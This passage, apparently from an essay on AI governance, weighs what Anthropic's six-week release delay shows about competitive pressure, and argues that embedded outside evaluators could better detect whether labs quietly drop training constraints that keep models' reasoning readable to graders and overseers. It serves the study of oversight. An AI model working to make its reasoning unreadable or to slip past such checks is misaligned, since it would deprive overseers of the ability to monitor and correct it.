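The episode shows that a leading lab can accept a delay for the sake of security and alignment while its rivals keep going. Anthropic announced the delay less than two weeks after its shares began trading. This is evidence against the view that competition leaves labs no choice, but it is a single case from a company that presents itself as unusually careful, and the modelled sacrifice is small.

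The six-week delay reveals almost nothing about training constraints. Amodei named alignment as a reason for it but did not describe any change to the RL stage. Anthropic could use the time to tighten those constraints, or leave them as they are and work on something else. The delay is also temporary, whereas a lab that keeps its models' reasoning readable gives up some efficiency in every model it trains.

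The delay was also public, which makes it a poor guide to what labs do in private. The strategy Amodei calls a "Race to the Top" depends on visibility. A company becomes known for adopting a responsible practice, and candidates who accept its job offers tell the companies they turned down that the practice was the reason, which makes other companies more interested in it. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, objects that Anthropic's example also encourages others to race towards superintelligence, and worries that candidates may cite a practice mainly to show that they fit in. A simpler problem for anchors is that candidates can't choose a company for its β if the company keeps β secret.

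Amodei's proposal for embedded evaluators would do more to expose hidden choices than the delay does. These evaluators are outsiders with roughly an employee's access, who would judge whether a company's safety practices are adequate and check that they work as described. Anthropic has begun working with some voluntarily, and Amodei wants a law that requires all frontier companies to admit them. An evaluator with that access could see whether a new run had dropped a penalty, changed the architecture or let graders read the reasoning. The AI Futures Project supports this proposal, although it disagrees with Amodei on much else. Evaluators could best protect training constraints if they saw the settings before a run began, when they are still easy to change, and could report what they found to a regulator.
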